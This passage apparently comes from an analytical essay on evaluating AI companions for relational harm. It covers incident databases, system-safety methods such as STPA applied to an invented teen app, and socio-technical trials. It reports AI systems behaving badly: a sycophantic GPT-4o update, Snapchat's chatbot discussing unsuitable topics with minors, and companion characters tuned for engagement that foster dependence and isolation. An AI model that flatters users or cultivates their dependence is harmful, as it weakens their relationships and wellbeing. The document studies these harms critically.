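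Better classifiers should reduce these errors, but some of them come from missing facts. Suppose a man writes that his girlfriend lies about where she goes, and asks how he can find out the truth. She may be deceiving him, or he may be a controlling partner who regards every evening she spends with friends as a betrayal, and who may sincerely believe he is the victim. He could write the same message in either case, and the girlfriend, who could clarify the situation, is not consulted.

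No model that reads only his message can tell these cases apart, however capable it is. This is good evidence for the in-principle version of the claim, but only for requests whose harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Some requests are wrong in almost any circumstances, such as asking for help to keep up a false identity in order to get money from someone. HRGuard treats those signs as especially serious, and a filter can act on them without knowing anything about the person being deceived.

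Human advisers often hear only one side too. But a friend may know both people, and Wang and Luppi point out that both members of a couple know about their therapist. A chatbot can partly make up for the missing perspective by asking how the other person would describe events and by saying that it has heard one account. Work by Cheng and colleagues suggests these steps could help in ordinary quarrels. They would do little to stop a determined manipulator, who can invent the answers.

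*Agentic Relationship Harm* warns that secrecy or rapid intimacy, which it labels as signs of manipulation, may be normal or protective in some cultures. For example, a young woman whose family would punish her for a relationship has good reason to keep it secret. The paper also warns that companies could regard the problem as solved once they have a working filter, although the paper's first filter checked only text, not what an agent stores in memory or does with its tools.

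### What reported incidents show

Databases of reported incidents give some idea of how often AI harms people who never used it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents and found that most had harmed someone other than the user. The most common cause was malicious use, often involving faked images, audio or video of real people. The person who gains from such a tool bears little of the risk, which weakens one of the usual pressures on a company to make its product safer.

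*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest came from two smaller databases. Two researchers coded each incident for the harm to individuals, the harm to society and one primary failure, the one that most directly led to the harm.

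| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

One case that Jiao and colleagues describe in detail took place in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023. Students at a secondary school used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. The researchers coded the case as malicious use. The girls had never opened the app, so no safeguard that relied on their use of it could have protected them.

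A safeguard in the image generator could have protected them. Jiao and colleagues recommend restricting what such tools will produce and verifying that the person in the picture consents, so technical measures can sometimes prevent harm to outsiders. In this case the software worked as intended, and its makers would have learned nothing new from a test. The case supports the structural version of the claim more than the in-principle one.

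Jiao and colleagues conclude from their counts that testing a model is not enough to anticipate the harms to children that reports most often document. The counts support this conclusion less than they appear to, because harms that testing prevents never enter the database. Suppose model faults and deployment faults would each cause 1,000 incidents without intervention, and testing prevents 80% of those from model faults. The database would then contain 200 incidents from model faults and 1,000 from deployment faults, and model faults would have a low share because testing worked. The dataset also doesn't record whether the systems involved had passed any safety tests.

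The boundary between model and context is also debatable. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this mainly as a failure of context, but a tester with a teenager's account could have found it before release. Their deployment group also includes 146 incidents of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, among them the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The steering trial showed that engineers can adjust some of that behaviour in the model itself. Moving those 146 incidents to the model-behaviour group would raise its share from 15% to 26%, though deployment would still be the largest group at 48%.

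The two coders agreed only moderately on the primary failure, with a reliability score of 0.67. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing closely related codes, such as a breach of social norms and a breach of regulations. Both belong to the deployment group, so the four group totals may be more reliable than the score suggests.

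The results also depend on the choice of sources. Li and colleagues left out the OECD monitor because it gathers incidents automatically and defines them more broadly, yet it supplied 86% of the children's cases. All of these databases are also more likely to capture sudden, visible events. They include a robotaxi's failure to stop for a school bus, which has nothing to do with relationships, but would probably miss a teenager who gradually stopped seeing friends. The study is best read as a record of what gets reported about children and AI, only part of which is relational harm.

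### The same system in a different setting

In another of the detailed cases, in 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues call the error ordinary. They attribute the severity of the harm to the school's procedure, which by their account did not require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response.

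A school's safety depends partly on its procedure for handling alarms, which the detector's accuracy score doesn't measure. As a hypothetical example, suppose the detector raises one false alarm in every 100,000 scans, and a school scans 1,500 students twice a day for 180 days. That is 540,000 scans and about five false alarms a year. If every alarm brings armed police, they will respond to all of these false alarms. If a staff member checks the image first and catches nine errors in ten, police will respond to a false alarm about once every two years, even though the detector is no more accurate.

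Jiao and colleagues still had to code the case as a model failure, because each incident gets only one primary code and the detector's mistake came first. This coding rule can hide the role of the setting, just as it can hide the role of the model in the Snapchat case.

For chatbots, the setting includes what the product is for and who uses it. Jiao and colleagues describe how a general-purpose model that passes standard safety tests can end up inside a companion app. The app may ask for the user's age without checking it, and its store rating doesn't control what the companion says. None of these safeguards covers a child who becomes dependent on the companion over several weeks. Jiao and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't count such cases.

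A companion app also steers people towards personal matters, the topic that produced more reliance in the steering trial. It may add a character with a name, a history and affection for the user. The developer of the underlying model cannot test a character that another company has not yet written, but that company can test the finished app.

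## How harm arises when no component has failed

A companion app could harm users even if the company behind it tests the finished product and the model, the age check and the parental alerts all work as specified. The harm could come from the way those parts interact with each other and with the users' lives. Engineers know this pattern from older technologies, and their explanation of it is the main theoretical support for the claim that no test of a model alone can, even in principle, show that it is safe in relationships.

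### Accidents in which every part works

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks could drag the cars ashore. The device and the ferries both met their specifications, so a thorough test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

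Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes a book by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Practitioners of system safety, the engineering tradition that starts from this idea, describe safety as emergent, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact. By contrast, an engineer can find an aircraft's weight by weighing each part and adding up the results.

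According to Leveson and Thomas, studying parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and there are no feedback loops between parts. A static test of a chatbot relies on both conditions, but a long relationship can break them. What the model writes affects what the user writes next, and over months it may affect whom he sees. If he sees his friends less, he has more empty evenings and more reason to open the app.

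In a hypothetical example, 10,000 teenagers use an app. Of these, 9,000 have plenty of friends, and 0.1% of them (9) come to harm. The other 1,000 are isolated, and 5% of them (50) come to harm, for a total of 59 cases. The company then advertises to lonely teenagers until half of its 10,000 users are isolated. At the same rates of harm, the total rises to 255 cases, 5 among those with friends and 250 among the isolated. The number of cases more than quadruples, but the model's test scores stay the same because the model hasn't changed.

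The in-principle version of this argument applies only to models that can harm some people in some settings, which probably includes any model good enough to be a companion. If a model were harmless in every setting, perhaps because it refused all personal conversation, testers could in principle establish that by examining the model alone.

### From inevitable accidents to lost control

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an early theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He also thought that extra safeguards can make things worse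 because they add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow's argument too pessimistic. They accept it as a case against relying on backup devices, but say engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts. They treat safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when nobody keeps the system within safe limits.

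Control can weaken slowly and for ordinary reasons. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The authorities had earlier closed a government water-testing laboratory. Nobody required the private companies that replaced it to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials could still act but no longer knew when they needed to.

Walkerton is a better guide to companion apps than a reactor accident is. A friendship takes months to lapse, so the system is what Perrow calls loosely coupled, and there is plenty of time to intervene. But the people who could intervene may never learn that anything is wrong.

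### Analysing an invented app step by step

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An example is its use on Wren, an invented companion app for 13- to 17-year-olds. Wren charges a monthly subscription, runs on another company's model and plays a character that remembers earlier chats. Some schools recommend it to pupils who seem lonely.

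The analysts start by asking everyone with a stake in Wren what they could not accept losing. Here they settle on two losses:

- L1: A teenager dies or is injured.
- L2: A teenager loses friendships, or the practice it takes to form them.

They then identify the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions:

- H1: Time with Wren keeps replacing a teenager's time with other people (leads to L2).
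- H2: A teenager is in crisis and no adult who could help knows about it (leads to L1).

Loneliness is not on the list of hazards because Wren's makers do not control it. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind. "A teenager confides in Wren" is not a hazard either, since the app exists for that purpose. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that time with Wren must not keep replacing time with people, and if it does, somebody must notice and act.

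The second step is to map the control structure, which records who can influence what and what information comes back to them.

| Controller | What they can change | What they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Wren's executives | Targets and budgets | Renewals and revenue |
| Product team | The character, notifications, time limits | Session lengths, ratings, test scores |
| Model and app | Replies, reminders, alerts | What the teenager types |
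| Parents | Rules at home | Moods, visitors, empty weekends |
| School | Rules on phones, referrals to a counsellor | Attendance, who sits alone at lunch |

As the table shows, parents and teachers may notice that a teenager has stopped meeting friends, but they cannot change how Wren behaves. The product team can change its behavior but sees only session lengths, ratings and test scores, which do not show whether users still meet their friends.

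In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe, and they insist on stating the context, because designers would never have included an action that was always unsafe. Suppose the action is Wren encouraging the teenager to spend time with someone.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Wren does not take it | The teenager has stayed in for five weekends and Wren says nothing |
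| Wren takes it | Wren urges the teenager to confide in a parent who is hurting them |
| The timing is wrong | Wren raises the subject only after the friends have stopped asking |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Wren drops the subject for good after one refusal |

The second row shows the risk of simple rules. A company that trained its model always to recommend family would fix the problem in the first row but worsen the one in the second.

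The last step is to work out why an unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might have no effect.

| Possible cause | Would a test of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The model accepts every excuse for staying in | Yes, if the test runs over several turns |
| The app deletes memories after two weeks, so the model cannot tell that this is the fifth weekend | No, but a long enough test of the finished app would |
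| The age check accepts any date of birth, so Wren advises an 11-year-old as if she were 16 | No, but a test of the age check would |
| The product team removed the encouragement because it shortened sessions and put a revenue target at risk | No |
| The school recommends Wren to a lonely pupil and then stops checking on her | No |
| Wren suggests seeing a counsellor, but the waiting list is four months long | No |

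A test of the model would reveal only one of the six causes, but the list is invented, so that proportion means nothing. A real analysis might find 50 faults in the model and one in the school. STPA is compatible with testing. Leveson and Thomas recommend using its results to write test cases, and the second and third rows could already be turned into tests. The last three rows describe decisions and shortages outside the software, so they can't be tested in the same way.

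An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that AI policy also work back from a harm to its causes. It criticises programmes in which people start with a component, imagine what could go wrong with it and then guard its output. Its example is the mental health harms that users reported after long conversations, which developers had not anticipated when they built filters for disallowed content.

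The essay compares this narrow focus to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and other failing infrastructure had contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The comparison also supports a narrow focus, because levees that held would have kept out much of the water. Showing that a harm has many causes does not establish which one is easiest to remove, and for a companion app it may well be the model.

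### Why organisations miss risks that somebody knew about

The revenue target in the Wren example has many precedents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, review past disasters and argue that people often knew of the hazard beforehand, but their organisations did not act on it. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model performs. The title means that a system can be unsafe at any score.)

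Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures below those the rockets were built for. Pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, because permission to object is not enough. OpenAI's expert testers had permission to say that the GPT-4o update felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

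The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted reports of incidents because they were confident in its design. Kroll and colleagues see the same misjudgment of risk in AI companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety. Staff at such a company would see a complaint from a user's worried friend as an oddity because the scores were good.

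They blame incentives for the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing was under business pressure, and it argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. This is the closest parallel to a companion app. A model may have a good record as a general assistant, but that record does not cover the different product a company creates by giving the model a name, a memory and professions of love.

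Kroll and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the appearance of safety without changing how it works. One way to detect it is to look at how the firm responds to a bad result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A chatbot developer could similarly narrow its definition of emotional reliance after a poor score, and if the definition was private, outsiders couldn't tell.

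These cases show how such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often they happen, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly. Other organisations have surely rushed and ignored warnings without a disaster. Measuring how much these habits raise the risk would require comparing the two groups.

They do describe one practice that seems to work. Large internet companies give each service an error budget, an amount of downtime that leaders agree in advance to accept. When a service exceeds it, the company delays new features. Leaders can overrule this, but the company deliberately makes that difficult. The practice depends on leaders who value a reputation for reliability, which downtime hurts. A user's lost friendships may not hurt a company's reputation, so a similar budget for users' dependence on an AI would probably need outside pressure.

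### How revenue from engagement could shape a companion

If Wren's subscribers renew each month with probability r, the average subscription lasts 1 ÷ (1 − r) months. That is five months at 80% and about 6.7 at 85%. At $10 a month, the higher rate brings in about $67 per subscriber instead of $50. So a more affectionate character that raised renewals from 80% to 85% would raise revenue per subscriber by a third.

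A company can make teenagers dependent on its characters without anyone there wanting to. A team that compares two characters and keeps the one with more renewals will drift towards whatever makes people renew, and any friendships users lose won't appear in its data. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings can push in the same direction even without a revenue target.

The strength of the incentive depends on how the company earns money. A company that sells advertising gains from every extra minute of use, while one that charges a flat fee spends more on computing and profits most from customers who renew but rarely talk to the model. The link between warmth and renewals is also uncertain. In the steering trial, the appeal of warm models faded over the month, although users' attachment to them mostly did not.

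The public evidence that this happens is suggestive. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update, where more frequent return visits counted in favour of a sycophantic model. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so commercial pressure did not decide the final outcome. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* describes internal documents from a lawsuit against Meta. The documents show safety staff repeatedly warning about the risks of AI companions to minors, while Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders resisted having a switch that would turn the companions off for teenagers. Meta says the documents are selective. Even taken at face value, the reported summaries attribute to Zuckerberg a belief in "choice and non-censorship" and do not mention revenue.

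The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) quotes a researcher at a social media company who said that directives from the top were about "making sure people keep coming back for more". Chatbot companies may work the same way, but the quotation is not about them.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from people arguing for a position. In a complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company's characters put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. Torney (2025), a child-safety advocate, told a US Senate committee that companies engineer companions to maximise engagement. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) adds that some products sold for practical uses also engage users emotionally. A letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website calls sycophantic replies a "dark pattern", a feature that undermines people's autonomy. These sources show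 that the concern is widespread, but they do not establish why companies chose these designs.

Chatbots became warmer between 2023 and 2025, as Kirk and colleagues found, but revenue targets, preference training and customer demand would all produce that trend. The best evidence is probably in the companies' own A/B tests. A record showing that a team saw reliance and renewals rise together, and launched anyway, would strongly support the structural version of the claim. Records of teams giving up renewals to reduce reliance would weaken it. Liability for relational harm would also give companies a financial reason to count it.

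### A formula that includes the setting

Some engineers want to put the setting into the risk calculation itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from a standard definition of risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a set of consequences. They add a variable for socio-technical alignment (STA), which describes how well the AI system, its human operators and the organisation work together:

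R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. STA can be anything above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 lowers the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged and a value above 1 raises it. STA in turn depends on three parts:

STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical part includes how clearly the system communicates its limits. The human part covers operators' competence and trust, and the organisational part covers training and safety culture. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function f.

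Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model warns operators if a leak is about to reach a flammable concentration. They point out that adding a monitor for the model and a check on its input data could increase risk, because operators would have a more complicated system to understand and may receive conflicting signals. The standard formula typically gives a lower risk after such additions. Parental alerts could have a similar side effect if parents who rely on them stop asking how their child is.

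The proposal is not ready to be used as a calculation. Flehmig and colleagues state that × stands for interaction but do not define the operation, and they state that their case study does not formally validate the variable. If × meant ordinary multiplication, the setting could at most double a risk. The formula would then still give zero risk when a reviewer grades the invented man's 6,300 replies one at a time and finds no faults. The formula could also count the setting twice, because training and culture already affect how likely each scenario is.

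The human part of Flehmig and colleagues' proposal suits AI companions particularly badly, because it counts an operator's trust in the system as part of good alignment, and a teenager's trust in a companion may be how the harm begins. The proposal is more useful as a reminder to examine the organisation. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, calls for a similar examination without a formula, starting with whether the deploying institution's incentives match the public good.

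### Where the system ends

A sceptic can object that this kind of analysis has no natural stopping point. Wren's effect on a pupil depends on her school, which depends on its budget, which depends on voters. An analyst who includes all of that can always find a cause outside the model, and no company could finish the work. Kroll and colleagues concede that the boundary between a system and its environment is often "resistant to firm definition".

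Leveson and Thomas reply that the boundary is a choice, and the most useful one includes whatever the designers have some control over. For Wren's makers, that means the character, the age check, the revenue targets and what they tell schools. This boundary excludes the number of counsellors, which a government doing its own analysis would include. Leveson and Thomas also suggest listing no more than about ten hazards. The Knight essay also narrows the task, proposing that each company that deploys a system address the harms of its own use case rather than every conceivable risk.

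These limits make the work manageable, but they give power to whoever sets them. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry once promoted "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement" as the route to safety, where "engineering" meant designing roads, not cars. A company that makes AI companions could likewise leave its product's design out of the analysis by treating dependence as a matter for parents. The Knight essay proposes requiring companies, or at least giving them reasons, to involve outside experts in deciding where to intervene. That makes self-serving limits harder to set, but any finding that Wren is safe would still hold only within the limits the analysts chose.

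### Whether lessons from aircraft apply to friendship

Aircraft have a defined minimum separation, but there is no agreed safe limit on a teenager's use of a chatbot. An hour every evening might isolate one user and help another cope. Cost is a further obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA is labour-intensive, needs experts and is mainly used in fields such as aviation, where losses can include deaths. Leveson and Thomas report that it cost much less than older methods in comparisons, but a company that now runs only automated tests would still find it expensive.

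Part of the answer is that STPA defines its terms broadly. A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, and *E-LENS* (2025) relies on that definition to apply STPA to ethical requirements for AI. "Control" includes incentives, culture and law, and it does not imply obedience, so the method can account for a teenager who ignores Wren's advice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have also begun to use STPA on advanced AI. Most important for companions, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards.

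The concepts therefore carry over reasonably well, but it is unknown whether the results do. The two studies of advanced AI concern people losing control of powerful systems, which is very different from friendship. Kroll and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the method suits systems that learn from examples instead of following a written specification. They also ask whether describing social harms in engineering language leaves out much of what matters about them. H1 has this problem because it refers to time with other people, and a teenager can eat lunch with classmates every day without feeling close to any of them.

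Wren's analysts could define the hazard better after talking to teenagers, but they would still be doing a worst-case analysis. Such an analysis can show that a four-month wait for a counsellor might lead to harm, but not how often it does or whether changing the model would help more.

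## Evaluating people and models together

A socio-technical evaluation tests the model and also measures what happens to the people who use it. It costs more and takes longer than a model test, but it can show how often a companion app isolates people and whether changing the model would help more than hiring another counsellor. Researchers can't learn either of these from the model's responses to prompts alone.

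### Three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers what widespread use does to institutions and society.

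They list emotional dependence among the harms to evaluate, but their worked example is misinformation. Applied to emotional reliance, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What evaluators would measure | What they would find in the case of the man who stays in | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the model professes affection, asks the user to return or accepts an excuse for staying in | No faulty reply | The model's developer |
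| Human interaction | Whether users grow attached and see their friends less | He has stopped seeing his friends | The company that runs the app |
| Systemic impact | How friends, families, clubs and counselling services change as companions spread | His friends have lost him too | Governments and other outsiders |

The last column follows Weidinger and colleagues, who say independent auditors should also test capabilities. The layers have no fixed order, and work on all three can start before launch, for example by studying the effects of a similar technology.

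Systemic effects are more than the sum of effects on individual users. Suppose that pupils at a school spend ten hours a week with friends. Half of them get a companion app and cut this to eight hours. The other half then find their friends less available and drop to nine hours. A trial that compares the two halves will find that the app reduces time with friends by one hour, although users lost two hours and everyone else lost one. A comparison with schools that don't have the app would reveal both losses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising whole groups when participants can affect each other, though randomising by school requires many schools.

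The US National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), record similar effects. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff had relied on those calls as a rest between hard ones, and their stress and anxiety rose. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University cited a study in which team members collaborated less well after they began using Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. These are speakers' brief summaries and they concern workplaces, but in both cases an evaluator who tested only the software would have missed the problem.

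Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The imbalance probably has more to do with time and expense than with principle, since a developer can run a benchmark every day.

### What an interactive evaluation involves

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to evaluate AI at the human interaction layer. An interactive evaluation follows a conversation as the model and user respond to each other, measures how use affects people over time, or does both. One of the paper's criticisms of static tests is that they assume a universal user. Models adapt to whoever is writing, and may respond differently to someone who treats them as a friend than to someone who treats them as a tool. A fixed set of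 prompts will miss much of that variation.

Ibrahim and colleagues advise evaluators to begin by writing down how they think the harm comes about. For the man who stays in, the suspected path might be that training on users' ratings makes the model agreeable, the agreeable model accepts his excuses, he turns down more invitations, and his friends stop asking. This tells the evaluators what to vary (how readily the model accepts excuses) and what to count (invitations accepted). They then have several choices to make:

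- **Users.** People who chat with no particular goal may react differently from people who want help with a task. To learn whether isolation matters, the study needs both isolated people and people with full lives.
- **Sessions.** Slow harms require repeated sessions over weeks or months. Most existing research platforms support only single sessions, which Ibrahim and colleagues call a critical gap.
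- **Outcomes.** Questionnaires can track mood, beliefs and loneliness. Behaviour is a useful check on them, both during the conversation (what the user discloses) and after it (whether he follows the advice).
- **Comparison groups.** The groups should differ only in the behaviour under study, so that nothing else can explain a difference in outcomes.

The steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues follows this pattern closely. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used established questionnaires to measure loneliness, social connectedness, depression, anxiety and wellbeing before and after the month. The optional goodbye gave them a measure of behaviour to compare with the ratings. Of those who had daily conversations, 89% completed the study.

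*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) borrows a test of realism from psychology. The test is how closely a study's context, its materials and people's responses match real life. The steering trial does well on materials and responses, because participants held real conversations with a live model. Its context was less realistic, because participants were paid to talk to the model every weekday, and few people use a companion that way.

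A comparison group that uses no chatbot is harder to arrange. A third of the participants in the steering trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Suppose 80% of the people given a companion use it, while 30% of the comparison group find one on their own. The two groups differ by only 50 percentage points in use, so the average difference in outcomes will be half the true effect. Detecting it would take about four times as many participants as detecting the full effect.

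Even a clean result applies only to what the researchers tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports that combination of model, clinicians and workflow, not the model alone. A good result with British adults would likewise not show whether Wren, the invented app for teenagers, is safe.

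### Trials, diaries, participation and staged release

Trials are one of several ways to study people and AI together. The costs in this table are rough.

| Method | Cost and time | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | High; weeks or months, plus recruitment | Whether a feature causes an average change in users | Rare harms, and the reasons for a change |
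| Diary or interview study | Low to moderate; days to months | How and why someone's habits change | How common the change is, and whether the AI caused it |
| Participatory work | Moderate; weeks to months | What the people affected regard as harm | Whether that harm occurs |
| Staged release | Low for a company that is launching anyway; weeks or longer | What happens in ordinary use | Effects that appear only once most people have the product |

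Diary studies can be very small. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people's everyday use of AI for four days. Most were in their twenties and good with technology. The study was too short to show how people react when a company replaces a model they like, and it would also be too short to show dependence. A diary kept for several months could record that a man had declined his fifth invitation in a row and what he was thinking when he did.

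*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that researchers may not need repeated sessions to learn how people see the companions they already have, because participants' early responses to a new chatbot largely matched their experiences with their own companions. A study of a new feature would still need repeated sessions.

Being observed can also change how people behave. At the National Academies workshop, Behrend described surgical students who performed unnaturally because an AI training system was recording their mistakes. Similarly, people who have to record every night how long they talked to a chatbot may start talking to it less.

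Participatory work addresses how much reliance is too much, a question that can't be settled by measurement. A widow may find an hour with a chatbot every evening comforting, while her daughter considers it a problem. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the workshop that people measure risk, but safety is a level of risk that a society agrees to accept. Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society added that power can determine who bears the risk.

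Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe two attempts to widen that agreement. In STELA, a Google DeepMind project, focus groups drawn from four marginalised groups in the United States discussed a model's replies. Researchers turned the discussions into rules for the model, and these rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and propose their own. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias.

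Workshop participants doubted that a process run by a developer could confer much legitimacy. In STELA, researchers, not community members, wrote the final rules. Keeping only rules with broad support, as Anthropic's project did, may also favour majority views, which is a serious drawback if the people most at risk from companions are a small minority. Participation might still improve a test, for example by replacing "time with other people" with a measure that teenagers recognise as friendship.

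In a staged release, a company gives the product to a limited group and watches what happens before releasing it more widely. This helps with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that evaluators have the most influence over a technology early on, when they know least about its effects. If the company chooses the first users at random, the release is also a trial. But the method is only as good as its outcome measures. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, a small staged release, used return visits as a measure of success.

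These methods work best together. Interviews can suggest what to measure, a trial can test the cause of an effect, and a staged release can show whether that effect persists in ordinary use.

### Why research with people is rare

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey respondents described their main area as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative, meaning ethics and philosophy (10). All four groups valued research with people more than they practised it.

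Respondents rated how much different obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time rated highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to drop a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. That study involved neuroscience, so it would probably have cost more than most, but even a much cheaper study would cost many times as much as a computational paper.

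The survey also asked how useful different methods would be for four AI risks, including the erosion of skills and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points above other methods. Technical researchers also rated these methods higher, but the margin was 0.32 points smaller. They were also more often unsure how to do such work (1.9 against 0.87 on the obstacle scale) and collaborated least with other disciplines.

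Some of their reluctance is reasonable, because a poor trial can mislead more than a good benchmark, and interviewees from other fields also criticised existing trials as badly designed. Other reasons have little to do with evidence. A theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss her human studies as "'woman' research", and a doctoral student described slipping such questions into a thesis that had to look to a supervisor like ordinary AI research.

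Bo and colleagues warn against fixing the shortage with a simple requirement to involve people. Such a rule could lead to what they call human-washing, which means including human subjects superficially to make a test look valid. A company might ask 20 employees to chat with a companion for ten minutes each, see no sign of dependence and announce that it had tested for it. Even if ten minutes were long enough for dependence to show, finding no cases among 20 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

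The study probably overstates how much the field values research with people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and their own contacts, and they acknowledge that people who volunteered for interviews probably already favoured such research. Industry researchers were underrepresented, although they decide how companies test their products.

### Can trials keep up with models?

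The main objection to trials is that a company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared in the year to July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication. In 35 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor, and only three clearly repeated any tests on a newer model.

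Iacono chose the studies for variety, so they can't show how common the problem is. The median delay was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. This suggests that journal publication causes some of the delay. A developer or public institute that runs a trial to inform its own decision can act on the result immediately.

Faster publication doesn't help detect harms that develop slowly. If isolation takes seven months to develop, a trial has to last at least that long, and the company may change the model several times in that period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of the study. That keeps the result interpretable, but participants may be testing a version that nobody else still uses.

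The best reply is that a trial can test a trait instead of a product. Iacono notes that a ranking of models may change with the next release, while findings about trust or learning often last longer. Kirk and colleagues show how to make use of this:

1. A trial varies one trait, here relationship-seeking, and finds how attachment changes with it.
2. Researchers score other models for the same trait, using 100 test prompts and a grading model. This needs no participants.
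3. They place each score on the curve from the trial to estimate how attached people would become.

The median 2025 model was below the setting at which attachment peaked, so a developer planning to make such a model somewhat warmer could reasonably expect more attachment without waiting for another trial. Ibrahim and colleagues argue more generally that once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to an effect, a static test for that behaviour can substitute for the experiment.

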